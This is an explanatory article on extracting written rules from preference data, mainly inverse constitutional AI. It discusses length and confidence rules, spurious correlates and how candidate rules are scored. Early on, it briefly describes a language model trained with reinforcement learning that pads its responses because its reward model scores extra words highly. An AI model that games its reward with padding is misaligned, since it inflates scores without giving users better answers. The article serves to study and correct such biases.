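# Length and Assertiveness Rules Extracted from Preference Data: Spurious Correlates and How to Handle Them

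## Preference data, extracted rules and what "spurious" means

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator (a person or an AI model) judged better. The prompt, the two responses and the label marking the choice make up a preference pair. Developers use these pairs to train and rank language models. More recently, researchers have built methods that turn a preference dataset into a short list of written rules, such as "select the more concise response". The lists often include a rule favouring longer responses, or confident ones. Such a rule can fit the sample well even if the annotators never cared about length or confidence as such.

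Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. One response reads: "You could try cold water and salt, though it may not come out." The other reads: "Blot the stain with a clean cloth and rinse it from the back with cold water. Work in a mix of washing-up liquid and hydrogen peroxide, leave it for half an hour, then wash the shirt as usual. Keep it out of the dryer until the stain has gone, because heat sets it." The annotator picks the second response.

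That response has 53 words, and the other has 13. It is also more complete, since it gives the steps in order and names a mistake to avoid, and more assertive, with no "could" or "may". Assertiveness here means how confidently a response states its content, whether or not the content is true. Any one of these differences, or a combination, may have decided the choice, but the label records only which response won. "Prefer the longer response", "prefer the more complete response" and "prefer the response that does not hedge" are all consistent with this pair.

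More pairs help only if some of them contain one difference without the other, and often none do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a complete response usually needs elaboration, so responses that are both complete and succinct are rare. In a dataset with no such responses, no number of labels could distinguish a preference for completeness from a preference for length.

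For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 pairwise judgements from practising lawyers on legal work written by a language model. They varied the quality of the work by instructing the model to raise or lower six qualities together, including completeness and willingness to take positions. The better documents were also longer, and the lawyers chose them in about 67% of comparisons. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs. If being longer helps a strong document as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Yang and colleagues still decline to call this a bias, because good legal work deals with edge cases and fine distinctions, which may take more words.

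### What developers do with preference pairs

One use is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Any feature that helps predict the choices can influence r, whatever the annotators had in mind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train a language model to write responses that score highly. If the reward model scores responses higher for extra words, the language model learns to add them.

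Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a widely used method, adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.

The third use is ranking. The French government runs a public website, compar:IA, where visitors compare the responses of two unnamed models and vote for one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The team publishes the votes for research and model development and uses them to compute a leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry model, this time with one score per language model. They warn that longer and more confident responses may win even when the information is no better, and that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference. Voters' preferences, including any preference for length or confidence, therefore affect both the models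 that developers train on the votes and the public leaderboard.

Many labels now come from LLM judges, language models prompted to choose between responses or grade them. Replacing people with judges does not remove the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the ratings that each AI judge gave to different answers to the same medical question. On one of its two datasets, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average.

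### From labels to written rules

It is hard to tell what a preference dataset will teach a model because, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, each entry records a choice without the rationale. Most datasets have only this label, but the annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had to add one to three sentences giving the main reason for each choice, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes also recording how annotators read the responses. Stated reasons help, but Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

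A reward model predicts which response an annotator will choose but doesn't explain the choice. A person can read, dispute and edit a written rule, and the rule may expose a habit of the annotators that nobody wanted to pass on to a model. A developer can also give the rule to an LLM judge to label new pairs, or use it to describe what a particular user likes.

The format of the extracted rules comes from constitutional AI, in which developers write a short list of principles called a constitution. A language model uses the constitution to give feedback on responses, and the developers train a model on that feedback. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) introduced inverse constitutional AI, which starts from existing preference choices and looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reconstruct them.

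In Findeis and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads individual pairs and proposes rules, and a later step keeps the rules that agree with enough labels. We therefore know only that the surviving rules agree with those labels. Findeis and colleagues state that they do not establish causes, and that quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. Some of the lists they extracted contain principles favouring verbose or redundant responses, which they doubt the annotators consciously followed. Clifford and colleagues likewise warn that it is easy to read too much into a constitution.

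### Four readings of "prefer longer"

"Prefer the longer response" can end up on an extracted list in four quite different ways.

The annotators may want length itself. A parent who asks for a bedtime story to fill twenty minutes has no use for a four-line one. Other people want brevity, and may want it even if they lose useful information. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined how a stored note that the user likes short answers affects a model's responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 70% of the information critical to the user's decision with the note, against 88% without it. Users may well be unhappy with that trade, but a wish for a certain length is still a real preference.

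Annotators may instead want something that tends to come with length. In the wine example, the extra words give the steps and the warning. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that more informative answers are usually longer, so annotators who pick the more informative answer will mostly pick the longer one too. If so, adding forty words of filler to the short response would not win it any more votes.

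Annotators may also use length in place of a check they do not make. It is quicker to see which response is longer than to work out whether hydrogen peroxide is safe on cotton, which takes knowledge or a search. Termignon and colleagues suspect that some of their voters do not read both responses carefully and go by length, tone or formatting. This shortcut could be dangerous in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning responses in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, even though longer responses were not reliably better on the points that matter for safety. If annotators judge this way, the forty words of filler might well win the vote, though an annotator who later noticed the filler would probably want to change their vote.

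Finally, the rule may be an artifact of the extraction procedure. A language model that must explain a choice using only the two texts can easily compare their lengths, but it has no access to the annotator's reasoning. Clifford and colleagues found that the basic version of the procedure frequently produces narrow rules about surface form. The annotators may have repeatedly chosen the more complete response, which the model described as "longer". Or a small sample may, by chance, have contained a higher proportion of long winning responses than a larger sample would.

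These explanations can all be true of the same dataset, because annotators differ in how carefully they read. Even the same annotator may check a recipe but trust a tax answer without checking it.

The rule "prefer the confident response" also has several possible explanations. Someone asking how to clean a stained shirt may want an instruction and no discussion. Confident wording may accompany better knowledge of the subject, it may reassure an annotator who cannot judge the facts, or it may simply be the feature the extracting model identified. Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators may also have favoured definitive answers as a reaction to models that hedge too much. Those annotators would have wanted less hedging than they were getting, which is a much weaker preference than wanting responses to be as confident as possible.

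### Spurious correlates

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious when neither causes the other and the link is due to chance or a third factor. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, starts from this definition. But when Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 machine learning papers for *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, they found only 12 that used a causal definition. Far more often, researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, caused harm, or was one that a human would not use. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data alone and depends on what the developer or user intended.

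For extracted rules, the definition of "spurious" has to include intention. A spurious correlate is a feature that predicts annotators' choices in a sample, even though nobody asked them to judge by it and they would not endorse it as a reason.

By this definition, length is not spurious when annotators want longer responses. It is spurious when it merely accompanies completeness, because annotators would give completeness as their reason. It is also spurious when annotators use it as a shortcut they would not defend, although the statistical definition would not count this case because length does cause their choice. An experiment showing that extra length changes people's choices is therefore not enough to determine whether the rule is spurious. A rule that comes only from the extraction procedure is spurious in both senses.

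Under this definition, an effect of length is not always a fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, notes that length bias is not well explained as a mere spurious correlation, since longer responses also differ in how much information they carry. The paper aims only to prevent reward models from scoring a wrong answer above a right one because of verbosity alone.

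Nor is a rule safe to apply everywhere because it is not spurious. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a reward that depends on how far a response is from an ideal level of conciseness, where the ideal differs between summaries and creative writing. Put in terms of length, with ℓ for the number of words and γ for the ideal number, their example becomes:

r = −β(ℓ − γ)², with β > 0

The longer of two responses then wins exactly when the average of their lengths is below γ. Between responses of 100 and 200 words, the shorter wins if the task is a summary with an ideal length of 60 words, and the longer wins if it is a story with an ideal length of 400. "Prefer the longer response" is therefore right for the story and wrong for the summary, although the annotators care about length in both cases. A rule favouring confidence also works only for some prompts. Firm instructions are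 appropriate for removing a wine stain, but a firm answer to "is this mole cancerous?" would be bad if it were based on a one-line description.

### Confounders and distribution shift

A confounder is a factor that influences both a visible feature and the choice, making the two correlated. Bell and Wang use the moon as an example. Its phase affects both tidal range and night-time light, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Completeness can confound length and choice in the same way, because covering more points makes a response longer and also leads annotators to choose it.

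The confounder can also be a trait of the person choosing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a dataset in which medical experts and lay users each write their own prompts. Experts ask about niche topics, which draw long, technical responses, and they also like detail more than lay users do. Long responses then win often, partly because they are shown mostly to people who like them. Someone who concluded from the votes that lay users want long, technical responses could be badly wrong.

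The moon example has another side. Someone could predict the tides quite well from the brightness of the night, because the link is stable. A spurious length rule can likewise go on predicting choices for as long as the complete responses are also the long ones. Trouble comes with distribution shift, a change in the prompts, responses or annotators between the data a rule came from and the data on which someone uses it. Movva and colleagues write the process behind a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities, which shows where a change can enter:

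Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, two responses)

The same rule may fit the choices less well, or the choices may even go against it, when the prompts, responses or labellers change. People may start to ask for summaries instead of stories. A new model may pad its responses, so that length no longer correlates with completeness. Specialists may replace volunteers as labellers and check facts that the volunteers took on trust.

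Anyone who finds "prefer the longer response" on an extracted list therefore needs to find out how the procedure arrived at the rule, what its score measures, and whether other datasets yield the same rule. They also need to know which of the four readings fits these annotators, and whether the annotators would still choose the longer response if nothing but its length had changed. The answers help determine whether the rule will hold for new prompts and models, and whether to keep it, reword it, or correct the labels or the training.

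## Extracting rules from preference pairs and scoring them

Findeis and colleagues state the goal of inverse constitutional AI (ICAI) as follows:

find the constitution c that maximises agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o is the original choices, and p_M(c) is the choices a language model M makes with the constitution c in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and n is the maximum number of principles, usually five in the experiments. A rule about length therefore counts as good if it helps M reproduce the original choices.

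Nobody can try every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm builds a large pool of candidate principles, scores each one separately and keeps the best. A length rule can gain an advantage at several points in this process.

### How candidates get into the pool

In the first step, a language model is given the two responses in a single pair and the annotator's choice, and it proposes rules that might explain that choice. The prompt specifies rules of at most ten words that focus on differences between the responses. For the wine-stain pair, a model might propose "select the longer response", "select the response with step-by-step instructions" and "select the response that warns about the dryer".

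The length rule is the easiest to propose and the only one of the three that would apply to, for example, a pair about the causes of the French Revolution. The ten-word limit also favors it, because a short rule has little room for a condition such as "unless the user asked for a summary".

The prompts also affect the wording of the rules. By default, the algorithm runs two prompts on each pair, and one of them states that the annotator was looking for bad responses and instructs the model to write rules that name a bad trait. Findeis and colleagues use two because a single prompt produced too little variety. Agreement on a synthetic dataset with reversed labels fell from 84.4% to 62.8% when they used one neutral prompt instead. The fault-finding prompt probably explains why they extracted the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", even though the annotators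 may not have thought that any response was too long.

The second and third steps remove duplicates. An embedding model turns each candidate into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. K-means clustering then divides the candidates into k groups, placing each candidate in the group whose average is closest to it, and the algorithm draws one candidate at random from each group. A rule therefore gains little from being proposed hundreds of times. However, the draw can decide the wording. "Longer", "more detailed" and "more thorough" describe different preferences but could easily land in one group, and a developer would then see only one of them.

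Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found another problem with the random draw. Many proposed rules fitted only the pair they came from (one concerned a user's interest in a hot sauce called Sahawiq), and such a rule could end up representing a whole group. They changed the prompt to ask for more general rules and took the candidate nearest the centre of each group. On 500 held-out pairs from a dataset about harmless responses, the constitutions from this version reproduced 60.55% of the choices, compared with 60.65% for the original algorithm. A second version, which also grouped similar pairs before proposing rules, reached 60.75%. Both versions differed from the original by the equivalent of half a pair. The changes helped more on pairs with a large gap in quality, where agreement rose from 71.2% to 73.8% with the first version and 76.2% with the second.

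### Counting the votes

In the fourth step, a language model goes through the pairs again with the surviving candidate principles. For each principle, it votes for the first or second response, or answers that the principle is not relevant. A principle's coverage is the share of pairs on which the model votes for either response, and its accuracy is the share of those votes that match the annotator's choice.

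The voting prompt forbids ties and tells the model to vote even if unsure. This probably raises the coverage of length rules, because two responses almost always differ in length. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini vote on 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the responses of two models. It voted on 97.1% of them for "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", but on only 12.8% for "contains redundant information". It is hard to believe that nearly every pair contained an overly lengthy response, so the model must have applied the first rule as something close to "is longer".

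The fifth step discards principles that do not help to reproduce the labels, along with any whose coverage is below a threshold, 10% by default. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes. For N pairs, coverage c and accuracy a, that is:

net votes = N × c × (2a − 1)

The table applies the formula to four rules that Findeis and colleagues tested on the Chatbot Arena pairs. They picked the rules by hand as possible biases, so the ranking is an illustration, not the output of a full run.

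| Select the response that ... | Accuracy | Coverage | Pairs covered | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% | 97.1% | 4,967 | about 705 |
| provides a numbered list format | 62.3% | 45.5% | 2,327 | about 572 |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 11.4% | 583 | about 83 |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 9.6% | 491 | about −228 |

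The length rule ranks first even though it picks the wrong response in 43% of the pairs it covers. The list rule is more accurate but covers fewer than half as many pairs. The rule about a definitive stance is as accurate as the length rule but gets less than an eighth as many net votes because it covers fewer pairs. In general, a rule that covers every pair with 55% accuracy ties with a rule that covers a tenth of the pairs and is never wrong.

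This ranking can miss useful rules, such as the one about vagueness. That rule's votes go against the annotators' choices 73% of the time, which makes it the most informative of the four about the pairs it covers, because it shows that people were avoiding vague responses. The algorithm would discard it both because its net votes are negative and because its coverage is just under 10%. The opposite rule, "is specific", would have to be proposed separately and would also need enough coverage.

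The threshold is useful because a rule that covers very few pairs can easily fit them by luck. Clifford and colleagues used a selection method that allowed narrower rules. In one run on 520 training pairs, the selected rules had a mean accuracy of 88.0%, but half covered only about two pairs or fewer. Their mean accuracy on held-out pairs was 59.4%.

Broad rules can also score well by chance. If a principle is unrelated to the labels, each of its votes is right half the time, and its net votes vary around zero with a standard deviation of √(cN), which is larger for a rule with high coverage. Findeis and colleagues often used 65 training pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labelled pairs. With 65 pairs, the standard deviation is about 8 votes for a rule that covers nearly all of them and 2.5 for one that covers a tenth. A length rule as accurate as the one on Chatbot Arena would be expected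 to net only 9 votes, so a modest preference for longer responses is hard to tell from none, and the best of many candidates may simply be a broad rule that scored well by chance. On the 5,115 pairs, the standard deviation is about 70, so chance cannot account for 705 net votes.

Because the algorithm scores principles one at a time, several versions of the same rule can all rank highly. When Clifford and colleagues ranked principles by net votes on AlpacaEval, the top ten included rules favoring responses that were "more descriptive and elaborate", that gave "detailed justification" and that had "more detailed actionable steps". These rules may all describe one tendency in the data rather than show broad agreement on the value of detail. ICAI has an optional final round of clustering to reduce such repetition. Clifford and colleagues instead added principles one by one, each time choosing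 the one that most improved the majority vote of the list so far. The resulting lists were more varied but did not predict new choices any better.

### Different models, different votes

The score also depends on the model that votes. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) introduces an open-source toolkit that reuses ICAI's voting step, usually with a fixed list of 40 traits such as "is more verbose" and "makes more confident statements". The fixed list lets users compare datasets, because every dataset gets a score for the same wording. Users can also have ICAI propose the traits.

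The toolkit reports a trait's strength, which is its coverage multiplied by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. If a is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

The toolkit sets e to 0.5, so kappa becomes 2a − 1 and strength becomes c(2a − 1). Strength then equals ICAI's net votes divided by the number of pairs, so the ranking favours broad traits in the same way. The "overly lengthy" rule would have a strength of about 0.14 on Chatbot Arena.

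To check the model's votes, two of the toolkit's developers judged 101 pairs without seeing its answers. When both considered a trait relevant, they agreed on which response was more verbose 89% of the time, but on which was more confident only 67% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that assertiveness scores are less reliable than length scores. If two people often disagree about which response is more confident, it is unclear what a model's votes on confidence measure.

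Findeis and colleagues also found that the model tended to vote for the same responses as "more factually correct", "more verbose" and "more confident". They suspect this is partly because longer responses really are more accurate and partly because the voting model treats length and confidence as signs of accuracy. Comparing the scores of a length rule and an accuracy rule may therefore not separate the two qualities, since the accuracy score may partly reflect length.

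Another test compared the style of ten language models using votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then repeated the voting with Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the voter shifted the measured gap between Gemini and GPT models by 0.39 for confidence and 0.35 for conciseness, on a scale from −1 to 1. So even a trait as simple as conciseness can score quite differently depending on which model votes.

Clifford and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement on preference data. In their setup, a discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator votes on each principle for each pair, and an executor turns the votes into a final choice. The "annotator" is the voting model, not whoever labelled the pairs. They had six language models vote on the same 60 ICAI principles, using pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, whose conversations are often about controversial topics.

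When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time. Random votes would agree half the time. When one model repeated its votes, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 73% for different models, which matches its result for a refined set of principles. A single model is inconsistent on about a fifth of the votes, and changing the model adds about eight percentage points of disagreement. Different models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for one model with itself. These are averages over all kinds of principles, and votes on length alone may well be more consistent.

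### From a list of principles to a choice

Even if all models agreed on the votes, a constitution would not determine a choice. Suppose it contains both "select the more detailed response" and "select the more concise response". These rules conflict for the wine-stain pair, and the constitution has no instructions for choosing between them.

An executor can be an LLM judge with the constitution in its prompt or a simple majority vote over the principles that apply. When Clifford and colleagues gave both the same 30 principles, the two chose the same response in only 73.4% of held-out pairs. The judge matched the original labels 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%.

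The judge may do better partly because it can apply its own default standard for a good response where the rules are vague. This fits the original ICAI experiments on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the majority labels without a constitution and 68.5% with one. High agreement on such data is therefore weak evidence that the principles had much effect on the choices.

Findeis and colleagues dealt with this by also reversing the labels, so that the judge's own preferences would lead it to the wrong response. GPT-4o then matched 26.9% of the labels without a constitution and 66.4% with one, so the principles clearly made the difference. When they skipped the testing and filtering steps and chose principles at random from the clusters, agreement fell to 40.8%, which shows that the votes help select principles that fit the labels.

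Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles themselves, with a procedure they call ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and drops the candidate early if its coverage or accuracy is too low. In most of their experiments, the minimum accuracy was 55%. If accuracy is between 55% and 65%, a language model is given some pairs where the principle succeeded and some where it failed, and rewrites the principle. The new rules often include exceptions. For example, one favours concrete specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

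A length rule with 57% accuracy falls in the range for rewriting, which might add a useful exception of this kind. But the published algorithm might also drop the rule by chance, because it checks accuracy after every vote from the fifth onwards. A rule that is right 57% of the time has a 37% chance of getting no more than two of its first five votes right, and the algorithm would then drop it. The absence of a length rule from an ICAI+ list would therefore be poor evidence that the annotators did not favour longer responses.

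With the refined principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 78.4% of pairs, up from 73.4%. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, nearly matching the judge's, which rose only to 65.5%. This gain matters because a developer can inspect a majority vote far more easily than a judge's reasoning. Agreement between different models' votes hardly changed, from 72.2% to 73.0%, and the models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the new rules are less ambiguous but more complicated, which causes problems for the weakest model in particular.

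### Starting from the differences between responses

Movva and colleagues' method, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first identifies how the paired responses in a dataset differ and uses the preference labels only at the end. It avoids asking a model to explain individual choices.

An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract the numbers for response B from those for response A. The result captures how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret it directly. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs these differences from 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair. Under this constraint, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value that B does.

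To put a feature into words, a language model reads five pairs with large values for that feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check the description, Movva and colleagues have a second model read 300 other pairs and mark which response, if either, fits it better. They then calculate how closely these marks correlate with the feature's values. They call this correlation fidelity and drop any feature for which it is not statistically significant.

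The last step is a logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each feature predicts the choice:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how well the feature predicts the choice after allowing for word count. If responses with headings won only because they were longer, β for headings should be close to zero. ICAI may well return "prefer the longer response", whereas Movva and colleagues control for word count and look for what else predicts the choices. Annotators may therefore have favoured length even if it is missing from their list. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the regression does not establish causes.

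The AUC measures predictive power as the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to one that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, the features reached 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.766. A short list of readable features therefore achieves about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

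The features also partly match the reasons people give. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing. An LLM judge found that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with ICAI by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets and counting how many still predicted the choices after controlling for length and the other nine features. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs and 28 of ICAI's did. This test puts ICAI's length rules at a disadvantage, since a rule that only restates length adds nothing once the regression includes word count. When they put both sets of features into one regression, 34 of their own and 21 of ICAI's remained significant, so each method finds features that the other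 misses.

The order of the steps separates measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the paired responses differ in the relevant feature, so that the labels could reveal it. It is expressed if that difference also predicts which response annotators choose. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, no method could extract a rule about length, even if annotators cared a great deal about it.

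The way developers generate responses limits which rules an extraction method can find. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and varied in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to make their values diverse. Those responses differed mostly in content and had a fairly uniform style. A style rule would therefore have been much more likely to emerge from PRISM, even if the same people had annotated both datasets.

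### Reading a principle's score

A principle's net votes measure how well one model's interpretation of the principle's wording matches the labels on one set of pairs. For "overly lengthy" on Chatbot Arena, the net votes are good evidence that longer responses won more often than they lost, but they don't establish why.

Whole constitutions have the same limitation. Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on PRISM with two different language models and obtained constitutions that matched 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices. One emphasised understanding the user's concerns and staying in character, while the other focused more on inviting further discussion and giving practical advice. Anyone who saw only one might have mistaken it for an account of what PRISM's annotators wanted.

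A single rule's score depends partly on how accurately the voting model can apply it. Suppose annotators always choose the more complete response, which is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. "Select the longer response" will then have an accuracy of 80%, provided the voting model can tell which response is longer. To vote on "select the more complete response", the model has to understand the subject and notice what is missing. If it gets this right 75% of the time, the rule will have an accuracy of only 75%, even though it describes the annotators perfectly. With equal coverage, ICAI would rank the length rule higher, although no annotator considered length.

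## What published extractions say about length, formatting and confidence

The Chatbot Arena scores for length, lists and definitive stances come from a larger study by Findeis and colleagues, who used ICAI to look for biases in three sets of human judgements. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from Chatbot Arena and half from PRISM, and hand-picked those that might indicate a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini vote on those principles for 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, 7,490 from PRISM and all 648 from AlpacaEval. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the rules, with coverage in parentheses.

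| Select the response that ... | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| is more concise and structured | 42.7% (94.6%) | 42.9% (95.5%) | 47.4% (98.6%) |
| contains redundant information | 35.1% (3.0%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
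| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 49.1% (31.2%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
| avoids acknowledging complexity of the issue | 36.9% (25.8%) | 37.9% (10.2%) | 28.1% (4.9%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |

Findeis and colleagues hand-picked principles, mostly ones that had scored well on the first 1,000 pairs, and published results for 19 of the 400. So the scores show how well each of those rules fits the labels, but not how common such rules are among all the rules ICAI proposes. None of the candidates came from AlpacaEval, so that column shows how well rules from two datasets fit a third.

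### Longer responses usually have an edge

On Chatbot Arena, the longer response won about 57% of the time. The result for PRISM is almost the same, even though the models were instructed to keep their responses short. That instruction shortens both responses in a pair, but one is usually still longer.

The evidence from AlpacaEval is much weaker. GPT-4o-mini voted on about 520 of its pairs, and 52.2% accuracy is only 11 or 12 more correct votes than expected from guessing, a difference chance could easily produce. All three datasets lean towards longer responses, but only Chatbot Arena and PRISM provide good evidence of a preference.

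No annotator would cite excessive length as a reason for choosing a response, and the row on redundancy also supports reading the "overly lengthy" rule as simply "is longer". Responses with redundant information lost about 60% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 65% on PRISM, which suggests that annotators favoured longer responses but rejected obvious padding. These figures cover only the roughly 880 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini detected a difference in redundancy.

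The row for "more concise and structured" adds almost nothing to the row for length, and counting them as separate findings would count the same preference twice. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy is 42.9% and the length rule's is 57.1%, which add up to exactly 100%. The sums for the other two datasets are within half a point of 100%. GPT-4o-mini evidently voted for the shorter response and gave little weight to "structured". Someone who took the rule at face value might conclude that people dislike structure, although the rule about numbered lists suggests the opposite.

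Complete constitutions can be even more misleading. Findeis and colleagues ran the ICAI procedure on AlpacaEval six times, each with a different random sample of 65 training pairs. Three of the six constitutions favoured verbose or redundant responses. The one that best reproduced held-out choices began with "select the response that includes redundant information". But across all 648 pairs, the nearly identical rule in the table applied to only 47 and matched the recorded preference in 21 of them. The voting models differed, which may explain some of the gap, but a rule at the top of a constitution can clearly lack support in the larger dataset.

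An average preference for longer responses can also hide people who prefer shorter ones. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from two groups of PRISM annotators born in different regions. The first group's constitutions repeatedly favored concise responses, while the second group's often favored more detail. The first group's constitutions reproduced 77.2% of that group's choices but only 37.9% of the other group's.

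However, every winning response in the first group's sample came from one model, Mistral-7B. The researchers wanted to know why the group liked that model, so they sampled 30 pairs in which the group's members had preferred it. "Concise" may simply describe how Mistral-7B writes, and the group may have preferred its responses for another reason.

### How much the length effect varies

The *Feedback Forensics* toolkit gives a second estimate for Chatbot Arena, using a different sample, voting model and wording. Findeis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare responses from 10,000 conversations held between June and August 2024. The trait "is more verbose" had a strength of 0.16, close to the ICAI rule's 0.14.

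They found a much larger effect in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs that each have labels from two experts, two non-experts and an AI model. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, and 0.37 in both sets from non-experts. Since strength is coverage times (2a − 1), and coverage cannot exceed 1, the accuracy a must satisfy:

a ≥ (1 + strength) / 2

In MultiPref, more verbose responses therefore won at least 65% of the time with experts and at least 68% with non-experts, among the pairs where the trait applied. The equivalent minimum for Chatbot Arena is 58%. Experts and non-experts in MultiPref judged the same responses, so the prompts and models can't explain the difference between the two groups.

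HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two responses, is at the other extreme. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report that its chosen responses average 956 characters and its rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. They also trained reward models on this dataset with length as one of four added features, and found that each feature had only a weak effect by itself.

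Chosen and rejected responses can have the same average length even when the longer response usually wins. For example, the averages are equal if the longer response is chosen in nine of ten pairs, where it is 20 characters longer, and rejected in the tenth, where it is 180 characters longer. A small gap in average length is a reason to doubt that a length rule would predict much, but it doesn't replace counting how often the longer response won.

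### Formatting matters even at equal length

The rule favouring numbered lists is more accurate than the length rule in all three ICAI datasets, but it applies to far fewer pairs. On AlpacaEval it applies to only 79 pairs, but it matches the labels on 58 of them, which is very unlikely to be luck. It even gains more net votes there than the length rule, 5.7 per 100 pairs compared with 3.5.

Responses with lists may also be longer. ICAI does not separate the two effects, but Movva and colleagues hold the length difference constant. They report each feature's effect as the average change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of that feature than the other response. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raise that chance by 19 percentage points, and the two responses differ in this formatting in 45% of pairs. This is the largest positive effect among the 22 features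 they could describe reliably for that dataset. They publish all 22, so selective reporting cannot explain why formatting ranks first.

Some descriptions that sound like length still have an effect after controlling for word count. On Reddit, the effect is +29 points for "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" and +31 for "gives concise, direct advice". Both descriptions probably reflect something else, such as whether a comment helps at all, so it would be a mistake to treat either as a finding about how long people want comments to be.

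Formatting has an even larger effect in Community Alignment, where writing a response in prose instead of a list lowers its chance of winning by 48 points. But annotators in that dataset also differ more on this feature than on any other. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs, so a rule favouring lists would describe the dataset well but be wrong for those annotators.

The evidence from PRISM is less clear. ICAI's list rule has an accuracy of 71.6% there, but Movva and colleagues found that a "single high-level response" without lists or step-by-step instructions did 5 points better at equal length. The control for length may explain part of the disagreement. The studies also used different comparisons, since Movva and colleagues kept only the best- and worst-ranked responses. And their description combines the absence of lists with a broad, general answer, so annotators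 may have been reacting to the generality.

### The preference for confidence depends on the dataset

The rule "presents a definitive stance without nuance" is 57.1% accurate on Chatbot Arena, where it covers enough pairs that this result is unlikely to be chance. It is 58.6% accurate on AlpacaEval, but it covers only 70 pairs there, so that result could be chance. On PRISM, it is 49.1% accurate across more than 2,300 pairs, so those annotators showed no overall preference for or against definitive stances.

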